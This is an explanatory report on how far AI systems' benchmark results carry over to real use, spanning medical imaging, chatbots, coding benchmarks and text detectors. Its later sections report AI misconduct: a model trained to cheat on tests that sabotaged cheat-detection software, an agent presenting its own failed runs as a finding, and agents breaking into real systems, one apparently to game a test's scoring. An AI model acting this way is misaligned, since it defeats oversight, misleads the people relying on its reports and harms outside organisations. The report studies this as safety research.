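More than half of CLIP's accuracy on drawings depended on having drawings in the training data. Without them, the model still learned something about drawings from photographs, since its 17.8% accuracy is far above guessing among hundreds of categories. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy.

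This may not matter much to users, because the model works if its training data include their kind of case. Problems arise with cases that are rare on the web, such as scans from one hospital's machine.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to make pictures that no web collection would contain. They rebuilt photographs as mosaics of other small pictures, covered them with stickers, or cut them into bent vertical strips. Most of the 58 models they tested did much worse on these than on older tests of blur and noise, which are common in web pictures. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. Training on similar pictures can hardly explain that result, so at least part of the gain in robustness is real.

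Broad training has helped with medical scans too. *nnFoundation* (2026) reports scores for networks that outline structures in scans, where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct outline. At centres included in the training, a network with broad earlier training scored 0.882 and the same network without it scored 0.876. At a centre left out of the training, they scored 0.833 and 0.796. A developer who tested only at the familiar centres would have seen little benefit from the broad training.

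### Can pathology models still recognise the hospital?

Pathology foundation models are large networks trained on huge collections of tissue images. They turn each image into a list of numbers, which other developers use to build tools for particular diagnoses. If the numbers also contain information about which hospital prepared the slide, any tool built on them could use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

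The numbers these models produce do record which hospital a sample came from. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study by de Jong and colleagues of ten such models. For all but one, the numbers identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy. When tools built on these models made mistakes, they tended to confuse samples from the same hospital. A later comparison by Kömen and colleagues scored 20 models on how strongly biology, rather than the hospital, affects which images a model treats as similar. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, where 1 would mean that the hospital had no effect. Models with more training data were generally more robust (a correlation of 0.692).

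*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested 20 models on three sets of images and ranked them in much the same order each time. This suggests that robustness is a fairly stable property of a model, so a buyer could ask about it. Most such tests use small patches of tissue, though. *HERO* (2026) points out that tests on whole slides, with real predictions about patients at several institutions, are still missing.

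Collecting images from many hospitals doesn't necessarily help an algorithm work in new ones. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, has samples from more than 140 institutions. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), each of its site codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A network that recognises the site can therefore name the cancer without having learned anything about cancer. Including many hospitals protects against this shortcut only if each contributes several diagnoses. The paper proposes training the model further on images of the same pieces of tissue made with several scanners and stains, so that it learns to give them similar numbers.

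### Methods that look for stable features

Researchers have designed many training methods to make models ignore whatever differs between sites. One of the best known is invariant risk minimisation, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes as a search for features on which the same decision rule is best at every site.

In an invented example, half the slides at each of two hospitals show cancer. Cell shape correctly classifies 80% of slides at both. Stain darkness correctly classifies 95% at Hospital A and 85% at Hospital B, because of how each laboratory prepares its samples. A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled slides will use darkness rather than shape, since darkness is right 90% of the time on average. At a third hospital, where darkness is unrelated to cancer, the model will be right half the time.

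Invariant risk minimisation adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small:

total = sum of each site's error + λ × sum of each site's (slope)²

The slope measures how quickly a site's error would change if the model became slightly more or less confident. It is zero when the model's confidence is exactly right for that site. A model that relies on darkness will be 90% confident, which is too low for Hospital A and too high for Hospital B. The two slopes cancel out in ordinary training, but their squares don't, so the model incurs a penalty. A model that relies on cell shape is 80% confident, which is right for both hospitals, so it incurs no penalty. If λ is high enough, training produces the model that relies on cell shape. It is ten points less accurate than the darkness model at the first two hospitals but thirty points more accurate at the third.

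The method can rule out an unreliable feature only if that feature's accuracy differs between sites. If darkness had predicted correctly 90% of the time at both hospitals, it would have looked as stable as cell shape.

In practice, such methods have done little or no better than ordinary training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test that compared eight of them with ordinary training on seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same kind of network and the same amount of tuning, and trained 45,900 networks in all. In settings left out of the training, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, invariant risk minimisation 66.0%, and the best method 67.2%. Many earlier papers had reported larger gains, probably because they compared new methods with a carelessly tuned version of ordinary training.

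A more favourable result for invariant risk minimisation comes from DomainBed's set of coloured digits, in which the link between colour and the right answer changes from one source to another, much like the stain in the example. When the researchers used data from the new setting to choose values such as λ, the method scored 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training. Without such data, it scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. The method can work on the problem it was designed for, but developers may need data from the new setting to tune it.

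In a newer comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about models that combine video, sound and other signals. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that specialised methods were only marginally better than ordinary training. This seems to understate the gains on some of their tasks. The table shows average accuracy in settings left out of the training. The first two tasks use video and sound as inputs.

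| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Training on the new setting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in different kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative opinions | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Gains of five and eight points are useful. One method came first on three of these tasks and second in the kitchens, though others sometimes beat it with different combinations of inputs. The method that did best in the kitchens came last on the motors, below ordinary training, so success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another. Data from the new setting raised accuracy by at least twice as much as any specialised method.

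Specialised methods may do better on narrower problems. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) adjusted pathology models so that their descriptions of slides differed less between hospitals. They report consistent improvements for several models and tasks, even when they had no data from the new hospital. A related method gained nothing on average in DomainBed, possibly because the difference between a photograph and a cartoon is harder to remove than differences between pathology laboratories.

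### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

In the Swedish screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The randomised trial MASAI assigned 105,915 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, 2026). The radiologists could also consult the software's findings.

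Gommers and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for standard reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives a specificity of 98.5% in both groups, so AI support increased detection without causing more false alarms. The radiologists with AI support also had 44% less reading to do, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field.

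This trial is much stronger evidence than an AUROC on stored images because radiologists used the system on women who had come for screening, and the women were randomly assigned to groups. The programme met its goal of finding more cancers with less work.

The trial provides less evidence on whether AI support saves lives, which is the ultimate aim of screening. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Combined with the share of cancers detected at screening in each group, these rates imply that about 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screenings with AI and 1.8 without, a 12% reduction that could be due to chance. So radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared before the next one. Most of the extra cancers would otherwise have stayed undetected for longer, and some might never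 have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

The trial also can't show that other countries would get the same result, because they have different patients, machines, radiologists and rules for reading mammograms. Some programmes have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so AI can't save a second reading. The review describes a study in South Korea, where single reading is the norm. AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant change in how many women the radiologists called back. This is encouraging, but the study wasn't randomised and the gain was about half the Swedish one.

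Even in Sweden, the result applies to one version of the software. Norwegian researchers compared that version with a newer one on stored mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader.

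### What do the successes have in common?

Nobody has run an experiment on the conditions for success as a whole, but a few recur in the cases that went well.

When algorithms hold up in new settings, the outcome they predict usually means the same thing in each setting. A drawing and a photograph of a dog have the same correct label, and doctors in Denmark confirm breast cancer by examining tissue under a microscope, much as doctors in Sweden do. Sepsis, however, has several competing definitions, and missed court dates depend on whether the court sends reminders. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) shows mathematically that when the same facts imply different outcomes in different places, pooling the data is not the best approach, and a model can do better if it is given the site each case comes from.

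Standard inputs also help algorithms hold up in new settings. In the Danish study *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, 94.7% of 272,008 mammograms had adequate image data. By contrast, Google's eye-screening system was accurate in India only after rejecting a fifth of the photographs.

Sometimes developers can standardise the inputs. *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system for detecting bent forks on lifts. The team trained three models in a laboratory, where they scored between 95% and 96% at locating the parts of a fork. At a working warehouse, the team placed the camera to match the laboratory view as closely as possible and took each picture when the fork reached a similar position. One model then classified 93% of 1,089 images correctly, while the other two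 classified 63% and 3% correctly. The best model had also scored highest in the laboratory, but by less than a point, so the laboratory scores did not indicate how badly the other two would do. Every error was a false alarm, so the images apparently included no bent forks, in which case a system that never raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

At a second warehouse, wires blocked the camera position. A wide-angle camera couldn't show all the parts of the fork clearly. The team estimated that it would need more than 100,000 training images to handle the changing background.

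Training an algorithm on data from varied sites usually helps, as the scans and the drawings suggest, but it isn't essential. Duke built Sepsis Watch at a single hospital, and it still did well in four emergency departments elsewhere.

Local adjustment can be as simple as choosing a threshold. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers set the threshold so that the software's specificity matched the 97.6% of the programme's first readers. The software then detected 68.3% of the cancers, compared with 68.6% for the first readers. The Danish researchers also matched their thresholds to local radiologists. Setting a threshold this way requires local cases with known outcomes, which a new screening programme won't have.

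The last condition is human back-up. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, and two read those that the software rated most suspicious. A radiologist could notice a cancer that the software had scored low, or dismiss a false alarm before a woman heard about it. The trial is therefore evidence for radiologists working with this software, but it didn't test replacing them with it.

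## Do language models and AI agents carry their test results into real use?

A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm can compare its patients with those in the alarm's training data, but nobody can make that comparison for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, and people then use them to draft leases, fix software or ask about a rash. These uses don't form a fixed population of cases that a held-out test could represent, so almost any use may be new.

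A use that looks new may also be similar or identical to cases in the model's training data. Companies rarely publish this data, and even their own staff can struggle to find out whether it included a particular document. A model that does well on a hard exam may be good at problems of that kind, or its training data may have included those exact problems. The researchers who studied CLIP could remove the drawings from its training data and train it again, but outsiders can't do that with a commercial model.

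Many language models now work as agents, which carry out tasks by running programs, editing files or browsing the web. An agent has to perform well over many steps, in surroundings that change as it acts.

### Medical advice from chatbots

Andrew Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots help the public make medical decisions. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) gives the main results. The 1,298 UK participants read descriptions of medical problems, then said what might be wrong and what they would do about it, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

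Doctors wrote the ten scenarios. One described a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and another a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models with no participant in between.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
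|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying conditions, according to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024).

The models had the medical knowledge, so the problem must have arisen in their conversations with people. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the chatbot incomplete or wrong information, and that the chatbot sometimes gave misleading answers. Slight changes in how people phrased a question could also produce very different advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that the models often named the correct condition at some point, but the person's final decision didn't reflect it. People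 had trouble picking out the good suggestions because the answers mixed them with bad ones.

Part of the gap arises because the researchers, when testing the models alone, gave them the whole scenario, with every relevant detail already selected by a doctor. Somebody with a headache has to work out which details matter, and the exam-style test leaves out that step.

The gap is also much smaller for choosing a course of action, which matters most because a person with a dangerous headache needs to get to hospital whether or not they can name the cause. The models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, and people using them did about 12 points worse, compared with a fall of 60 points for naming the condition.

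The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them better, or might be too frightened to describe them well. All three models are also several generations old. The study is strong evidence that testing a model without users can give very misleading results, but weaker evidence about how much a current chatbot would help.

### Have newer models fixed this?

Newer models don't yet reliably ask questions when a patient's story is incomplete, as a good doctor would. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on conversations in which the patient's story comes out gradually. At each point, the model could recommend some kind of care or ask for more information. When asking was correct, the models asked only 33.5% of the time, even with instructions about the task. More often, they recommended care too early.

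Another research team tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. *LLMs For Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that in more than half of the emergencies, the chatbot told patients to get checked within a day or two when they should have gone to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also tended to be less urgent if the patient mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms.

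*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failures come partly from the test. Its researchers tried similar cases on newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sending some as ordinary patient messages without a test's instructions and fixed set of answers. The format affected how often the models seemed to fail. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region, so the original result may still be right about that product. But a rigid format can make a test as different from real use as a perfectly described patient can.

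Medical training doesn't guarantee that people will benefit from using a language model. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed cases either with a language model or with their usual resources. The model did well alone, but the physicians who had it did not reason significantly better than those without it.

A chatbot's design does seem to matter. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares a chatbot with minimal instructions to two that led people through preparing for a doctor's appointment step by step. The researchers offered the study to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. People who used the structured versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated those conversations as more comprehensive. However, feeling prepared doesn't necessarily mean having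 a better appointment. Everyone in the study also used a chatbot, so it can't show that any of the three was better than writing a list of questions on paper.

### How a coding test wore out

Programming ability looks easier to measure in language models, because a computer can run the code they write and check whether it works. For a year and a half the most popular test was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024. It has 500 problems from open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read. For each problem, the model gets a bug report and the code from before a human programmer fixed the bug. It then writes its own fix, which is checked with tests it can't see.

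Scores had nearly stopped rising by early 2026. The best went from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains what the company found when it looked into the remaining failures. Its engineers examined 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had serious flaws:

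- In 49 problems, the tests demanded details that the task never mentioned. In one case they looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
- In 26 problems, the tests checked for extra work. One fix in the original project had dealt with three separate faults, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only the last.
- The other seven had various faults.

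OpenAI picked these 138 problems because a model often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500. But a model that solved every problem except the 82 bad ones would score 83.6%, not much higher than the 80.9% that models had already reached.

Models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Google's model gave details of one task and its solution when prompted with little more than the task's identification number. An OpenAI model had solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the task didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the software's published release notes while working out its answer.

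OpenAI concluded that progress on the test no longer reflected real programming ability, and it stopped reporting scores. Its conclusion is reasonable for the last few points, where bad problems and memorised answers could easily determine which model ranks first. But this doesn't mean that the whole 80% came from memorised answers, and OpenAI doesn't say how many problems each model had memorised.

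OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but it had similar problems. In eight months the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the flaws could raise scores, because some tests were so incomplete that a partial fix could pass.

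Both successive benchmarks were faulty, despite their makers' care, because they took their tasks from the history of real software projects. Programmers on those projects write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. The tests suit the people who wrote them but can be unfair to anyone else.

### Memory, bad grading and real loss

A model can score lower on a new test than on an old one even when its ability carries over fully. Suppose a model can solve 60 of the 100 problems on the old test. The grading wrongly rejects 10 of its correct solutions, but the model has memorized the published answers to 15 of the 40 problems it can't solve, so it scores 65. On new problems of the same difficulty, graded correctly, it would score 60, five points lower.

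If the model had scored 45 on the fresh problems, its ability really would be lower on new tasks. To establish that, a tester needs problems written after the model's training ended, engineers who have checked the grading, and some assurance that the new problems are no harder than the old ones. The rebuilt ImageNet test showed that this last condition is difficult to meet.

Memorised test items are the language-model version of data leakage, with the difference that the developer may not know it has happened.

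### What FrontierCode measures

A code fix can pass every test and still be something no project would accept, for example because it duplicates existing code. *Introducing FrontierCode* presented a benchmark meant to catch such fixes. Cognition, which published it and sells a coding agent called Devin, asked more than 20 developers to write tasks based on the open-source projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The model's work is judged by whether the maintainer would accept it into the project.

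Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the newer version, released in October. Each task has a list of weighted criteria, some of them essential. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Many criteria cover things the request doesn't state but a competent programmer would infer. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the model should fix both.

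These are some of the results on the two latest versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition made the new version harder on purpose, so the lower scores don't show that the models failed to generalise. The new version's reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and its tasks have 43% more essential criteria. But the old scores were a poor guide to how far apart the models would be on the new version. Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 were about ten points apart on the old version and nearly 28 on the new one. A company that chose the cheaper of two models with similar old scores might have ended up with one that was much worse at its larger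 programming jobs.

Memorised answers should be less of a problem for FrontierCode. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project originally adopted, so repeating that fix might not be enough. The projects are still public, though, and outsiders can't easily check the grading. Epoch AI, a research group that reviews such tests, gave the previous version the verdict "Not enough info" in *FrontierCode 1.1*.

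### Can models do the work of Epoch AI's staff?

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, also tested the models on tasks from its staff's ordinary work, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and drafting a short article. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November 2026 none of six recent models met that standard on any task. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's own index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, though.

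Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models averaged 65% in an earlier round in October, but every piece of work would have needed revision or a fresh start. The score doesn't measure how much of the job the models had done, since they may have satisfied the easier criteria. In one task GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

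A human researcher might make the first mistake, but the second is worse because someone who read only the report would have believed it. Models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In the November round they tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

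This is a small test at one unusual organisation, and an employee's first draft presumably needs revision too. But it explains how a model can excel on benchmarks and still not replace anyone, because much of a job consists of tasks with answers that are hard to grade, and benchmarks include few of these.

Models can also meet the standard on some tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

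### Success on unfamiliar tasks

Memory can't account for everything that current models do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that are designed to be unfamiliar and come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by trying things. Such games are about the hardest kind of test to pass with remembered answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 99.9% on them.

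Models have also improved quickly at longer games. In the spring of 2026, the best models struggled to win at all in the card game Slay the Spire. Six months later they won over 90% of their games at the basic difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The web has plenty of advice about this game, but a player can't recite a solution because the cards and problems are random and differ each time.

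*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test from the University of California, Berkeley. Its makers took 48 published computer science papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution, and gave AI agents five hours without internet access to write something better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28. Some of the papers may well have been in its training data, but remembering the researchers' code would only have let it match their results.

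So broad training does give models abilities that carry over to new problems. But these tests have a clear measure of success, which the agent can often use to check its progress. That may be why the results look so much better than those from Epoch's office or from the people asked to imagine they had headaches.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Schools and publishers sometimes use software to detect text that a language model wrote. These detectors are usually smaller language models trained for this task, and they can fail badly when the topic changes.

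Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, built a detector from RoBERTa, a standard model. Their data covered ten kinds of writing, including news, restaurant reviews and online arguments. They trained the detector on nine kinds and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each kind had been left out once. The AI text came from the same collection of language models throughout, so only the kind of writing was new.

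Of 5,000 human texts from the unfamiliar kinds, the detector gave 3,019 (60.4%) at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. Over 99% of all its predictions were above 95% or below 5%, and nearly all of the mistakes it made at these extremes were human texts classified as machine-written.

The average AUROC in the same test was high, at 0.934. The two results are compatible because AUROC measures only ranking. If a human essay scores 0.97 and a machine's scores 0.999, the detector has ranked them correctly, but a teacher who acts on any score above 0.95 will treat both as machine-written. The detector could still tell the texts apart fairly well, but its threshold no longer suited them.

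Suppose a teacher has 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a machine, and the detector flags all 100. At a false alarm rate of 60.4%, it would also flag about 544 of the 900 essays written by students, so roughly five in six flags would be wrong.

Setting a new threshold for each kind of writing helps, but it requires human texts of that kind. Shen and colleagues calculated how much machine text the detector would catch if each kind had a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of human texts. It caught 80.1% on familiar kinds and an average of 58.8% on unfamiliar ones. The loss was very uneven, with the detector catching 86.6% of machine-written online arguments but only 27.4% of machine-written news. Further training on ten human and ten machine texts from the new kind, combined with the original detector, raised the average to 69.0%.

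On one outside collection of answers by people and by ChatGPT, the detector caught 89.6% of the ChatGPT answers with the same rate of false alarms, so detectors don't always fail on new text. The researchers made this detector themselves, and commercial products may behave better or worse. But a school that knows only a detector's AUROC can't tell how many of its own students the software would accuse.

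### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

In all of these cases, a system became less accurate or less useful. A system can also stay just as capable in a new setting but use its ability to bring about the wrong result, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

Langosco and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past pits, saws and monsters to reach a coin. The program tried out actions, and training strengthened the ones that led to a reward, which it got for touching the coin. A computer generated the levels, so the program had to learn to handle obstacles in general instead of memorising a route.

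During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level, but for the test the researchers put it in random places. The program still dodged the obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, often straight past the coin.

Getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end had earned the same reward on every training level, so training could not favour one goal over the other. This is underspecification again, this time in the goal a system learns. Neither more levels of the same sort nor a held-out test would have helped, because the coin would have been at the end of those levels too. Varying the coin's position did help. When the researchers placed it elsewhere in only about 2% of the training levels, the program went past it much less often.

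When a program competently does the wrong thing, the failure is harder to notice than a loss of skill and, outside a game, could do more damage. If this program had lost its skill, it would have fallen into the first pit, and anyone watching would have seen the problem.

Language models can make similar mistakes. In *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*, Shah and colleagues (2022) gave the model Gopher examples in which a helper asked the user for missing values before working out a sum. When given a sum with nothing missing, Gopher still generated a pointless question, such as what the number 6 was. The examples were consistent with always asking a question before answering, as well as with asking only for missing values.

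In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, for example by making the tests report success without solving the problem. They had also given the model documents describing such tricks, so it learned to cheat sooner than it otherwise might have. It then behaved badly in situations unrelated to those tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting cheats, it sometimes sabotaged the software.

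The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training based on conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only by chatting to it would have thought the problem was solved. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated on the training tasks, but most of its bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared.

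This experiment shows that what a model learns from a reward can affect its behaviour well beyond the rewarded tasks, and that good behaviour may carry over less than the developers hope. Because the experiment was designed to produce cheating, it can't show how often the same thing happens in ordinary training.

### When the simulation was real

Developers test how well models can attack computer systems to learn how dangerous the models might be. They normally run these tests in closed environments with simulated targets. In 2026, several of these tests went wrong, and models broke into other organisations' systems.

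In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which its Claude models carried on with their tasks against real targets. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet.

This can be seen as a failure to recognise a new setting. In the tests these models were meant to face, every target was an imitation, so "attack the target" and "attack the target because it is only an imitation" led to the same actions, much as going for the coin and going to the end of the level did. The people who ran the tests had also given the models false information about the setting, which partly excuses the models' actions.

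The faulty set-up excuses the models' behaviour only until they find evidence that their surroundings are real. Anthropic concluded that the models had found such evidence, discounted it, and pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended, and didn't blame the set-up alone. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing.

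Anthropic's judgement seems right. The mistake about the setting explains how the incidents began, but a careful agent that was unsure whether a target was real would have stopped to ask, since a needless question does little harm and a break-in may do a great deal. The main failure was that the models' caution didn't carry over to real systems, although their skill at breaking in did. The incidents don't show how much better the models would have behaved if they had known for certain where they were. To find out, developers could give a model a harmless target along with clear evidence that it belongs to somebody outside the test. This would separate two things that had always gone together, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin.

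In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the test was scored. This incident is harder to explain as confusion about the setting, because an agent that breaks in for that purpose has recognised that it is in a test and is working towards a good score instead of the task its developers intended.

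## What should be tested before an algorithm is used somewhere new?

A good result at one hospital doesn't guarantee that a system will work at another, so each new hospital has to test the system itself. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work, since some systems will fail them. The order below suits a hospital, but a bank or a welfare office could follow a similar one.

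### Start with the goal

Before looking at the software, a hospital should write down what it wants to improve and how well it does now. "Use AI to detect sepsis" is too vague to test, so the goal should be more like "raise the share of sepsis patients who get antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 75%", with one agreed definition of sepsis.

Measuring current results before adding an algorithm may show that it would do little to improve them. At Michigan, most of the patients whom Epic's sepsis alarm correctly flagged got antibiotics promptly anyway. If antibiotics are late because the pharmacy is slow, predicting sepsis won't speed them up.

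Before adopting an algorithm, an organization should measure how well its staff make the same decisions without it. This gives no information about the model itself, but without it the organization can't later tell whether the model does better than its staff. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam's welfare pilot left the city with no direct comparison between the model and its caseworkers.

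### Compare local cases with the training data

The hospital should ask the developer who was in the training data, when staff collected it and with what equipment, and how they defined the outcome. It can then describe its own patients in the same way. Some differences will rule a model out, for example if the hospital treats children and the training data included only adults.

Other gaps are misleading because they come from how the data were collected. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours in which the rate of hormonal therapy use that individual clinicians recorded ranged from about 0% to 20%. A survey later found that clinicians who recorded high rates had asked about it more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counted. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*,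 warn that comparing the spread of inputs or outcomes can't by itself identify the source of such a difference, so somebody has to ask how each hospital collected its data.

More accurate measurement can even make a model's predictions worse. A model trained on rough blood pressure readings learns to give blood pressure less weight than it would if the readings were precise, so its predictions may be off at a hospital that measures more carefully.

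This comparison needs no outcomes, so it can't show whether the same recorded facts imply the same risk in both places.

### Run it silently

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, suggest testing a system on the hospital's old records and then in a silent run, where its scores can't influence anyone's treatment. Old records are quick to use, but they are more complete than the data a live system gets. A blood result may arrive three hours after the system has calculated a score without it, and a doctor may enter a diagnosis only when the patient goes home. A silent run exposes these delays and shows how many alerts the system would raise each day.

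The silent run has to last long enough to include enough cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 in the rarer outcome group. If a system catches 80% of 20 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. With 100 cases, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. If 4% of patients have the condition, the run needs about 2,500 patients to find 100 cases.

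An algorithm's AUROC may be lower at a hospital than in the developer's data simply because the hospital's patients are more alike than the developer's. Van Calster and colleagues report that the median AUROC of 104 cardiovascular disease models fell from 0.76 in the developers' data to 0.64 in outside tests. About a third of that fall occurred because the outside patients were more alike.

Youssef and colleagues would then adjust the model with data from the silent run. That may well improve it, but the result is a new model, which the hospital needs to test on later patients. A silent run also can't show what staff will do when they see the scores.

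### Choose a threshold

The developer's threshold is only a starting point. Four health systems would have needed thresholds from 14 to 37 for Epic's sepsis alarm to catch the same share of cases. A silent run lets a hospital count what each threshold would have produced. In this invented example, the run covers 10,000 patients over 100 days, and 200 of them have the condition:

| Threshold | Cases caught | False alerts | Alerts per day | Positive predictive value |
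|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 170 (85%) | 1,530 | 17 | 10% |
| Middle | 130 (65%) | 520 | 6.5 | 20% |
| High | 80 (40%) | 120 | 2 | 40% |

If the nurses can check only ten patients a day, they can't check every alert at the low threshold. If the hospital could hire more nurses, it would have to decide whether catching more cases is worth the extra false alerts. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 40 more cases and adds 1,010 false alerts, or about 25 for each extra case. The move is worthwhile only if missing a case is at least 25 times as bad as a false alert.

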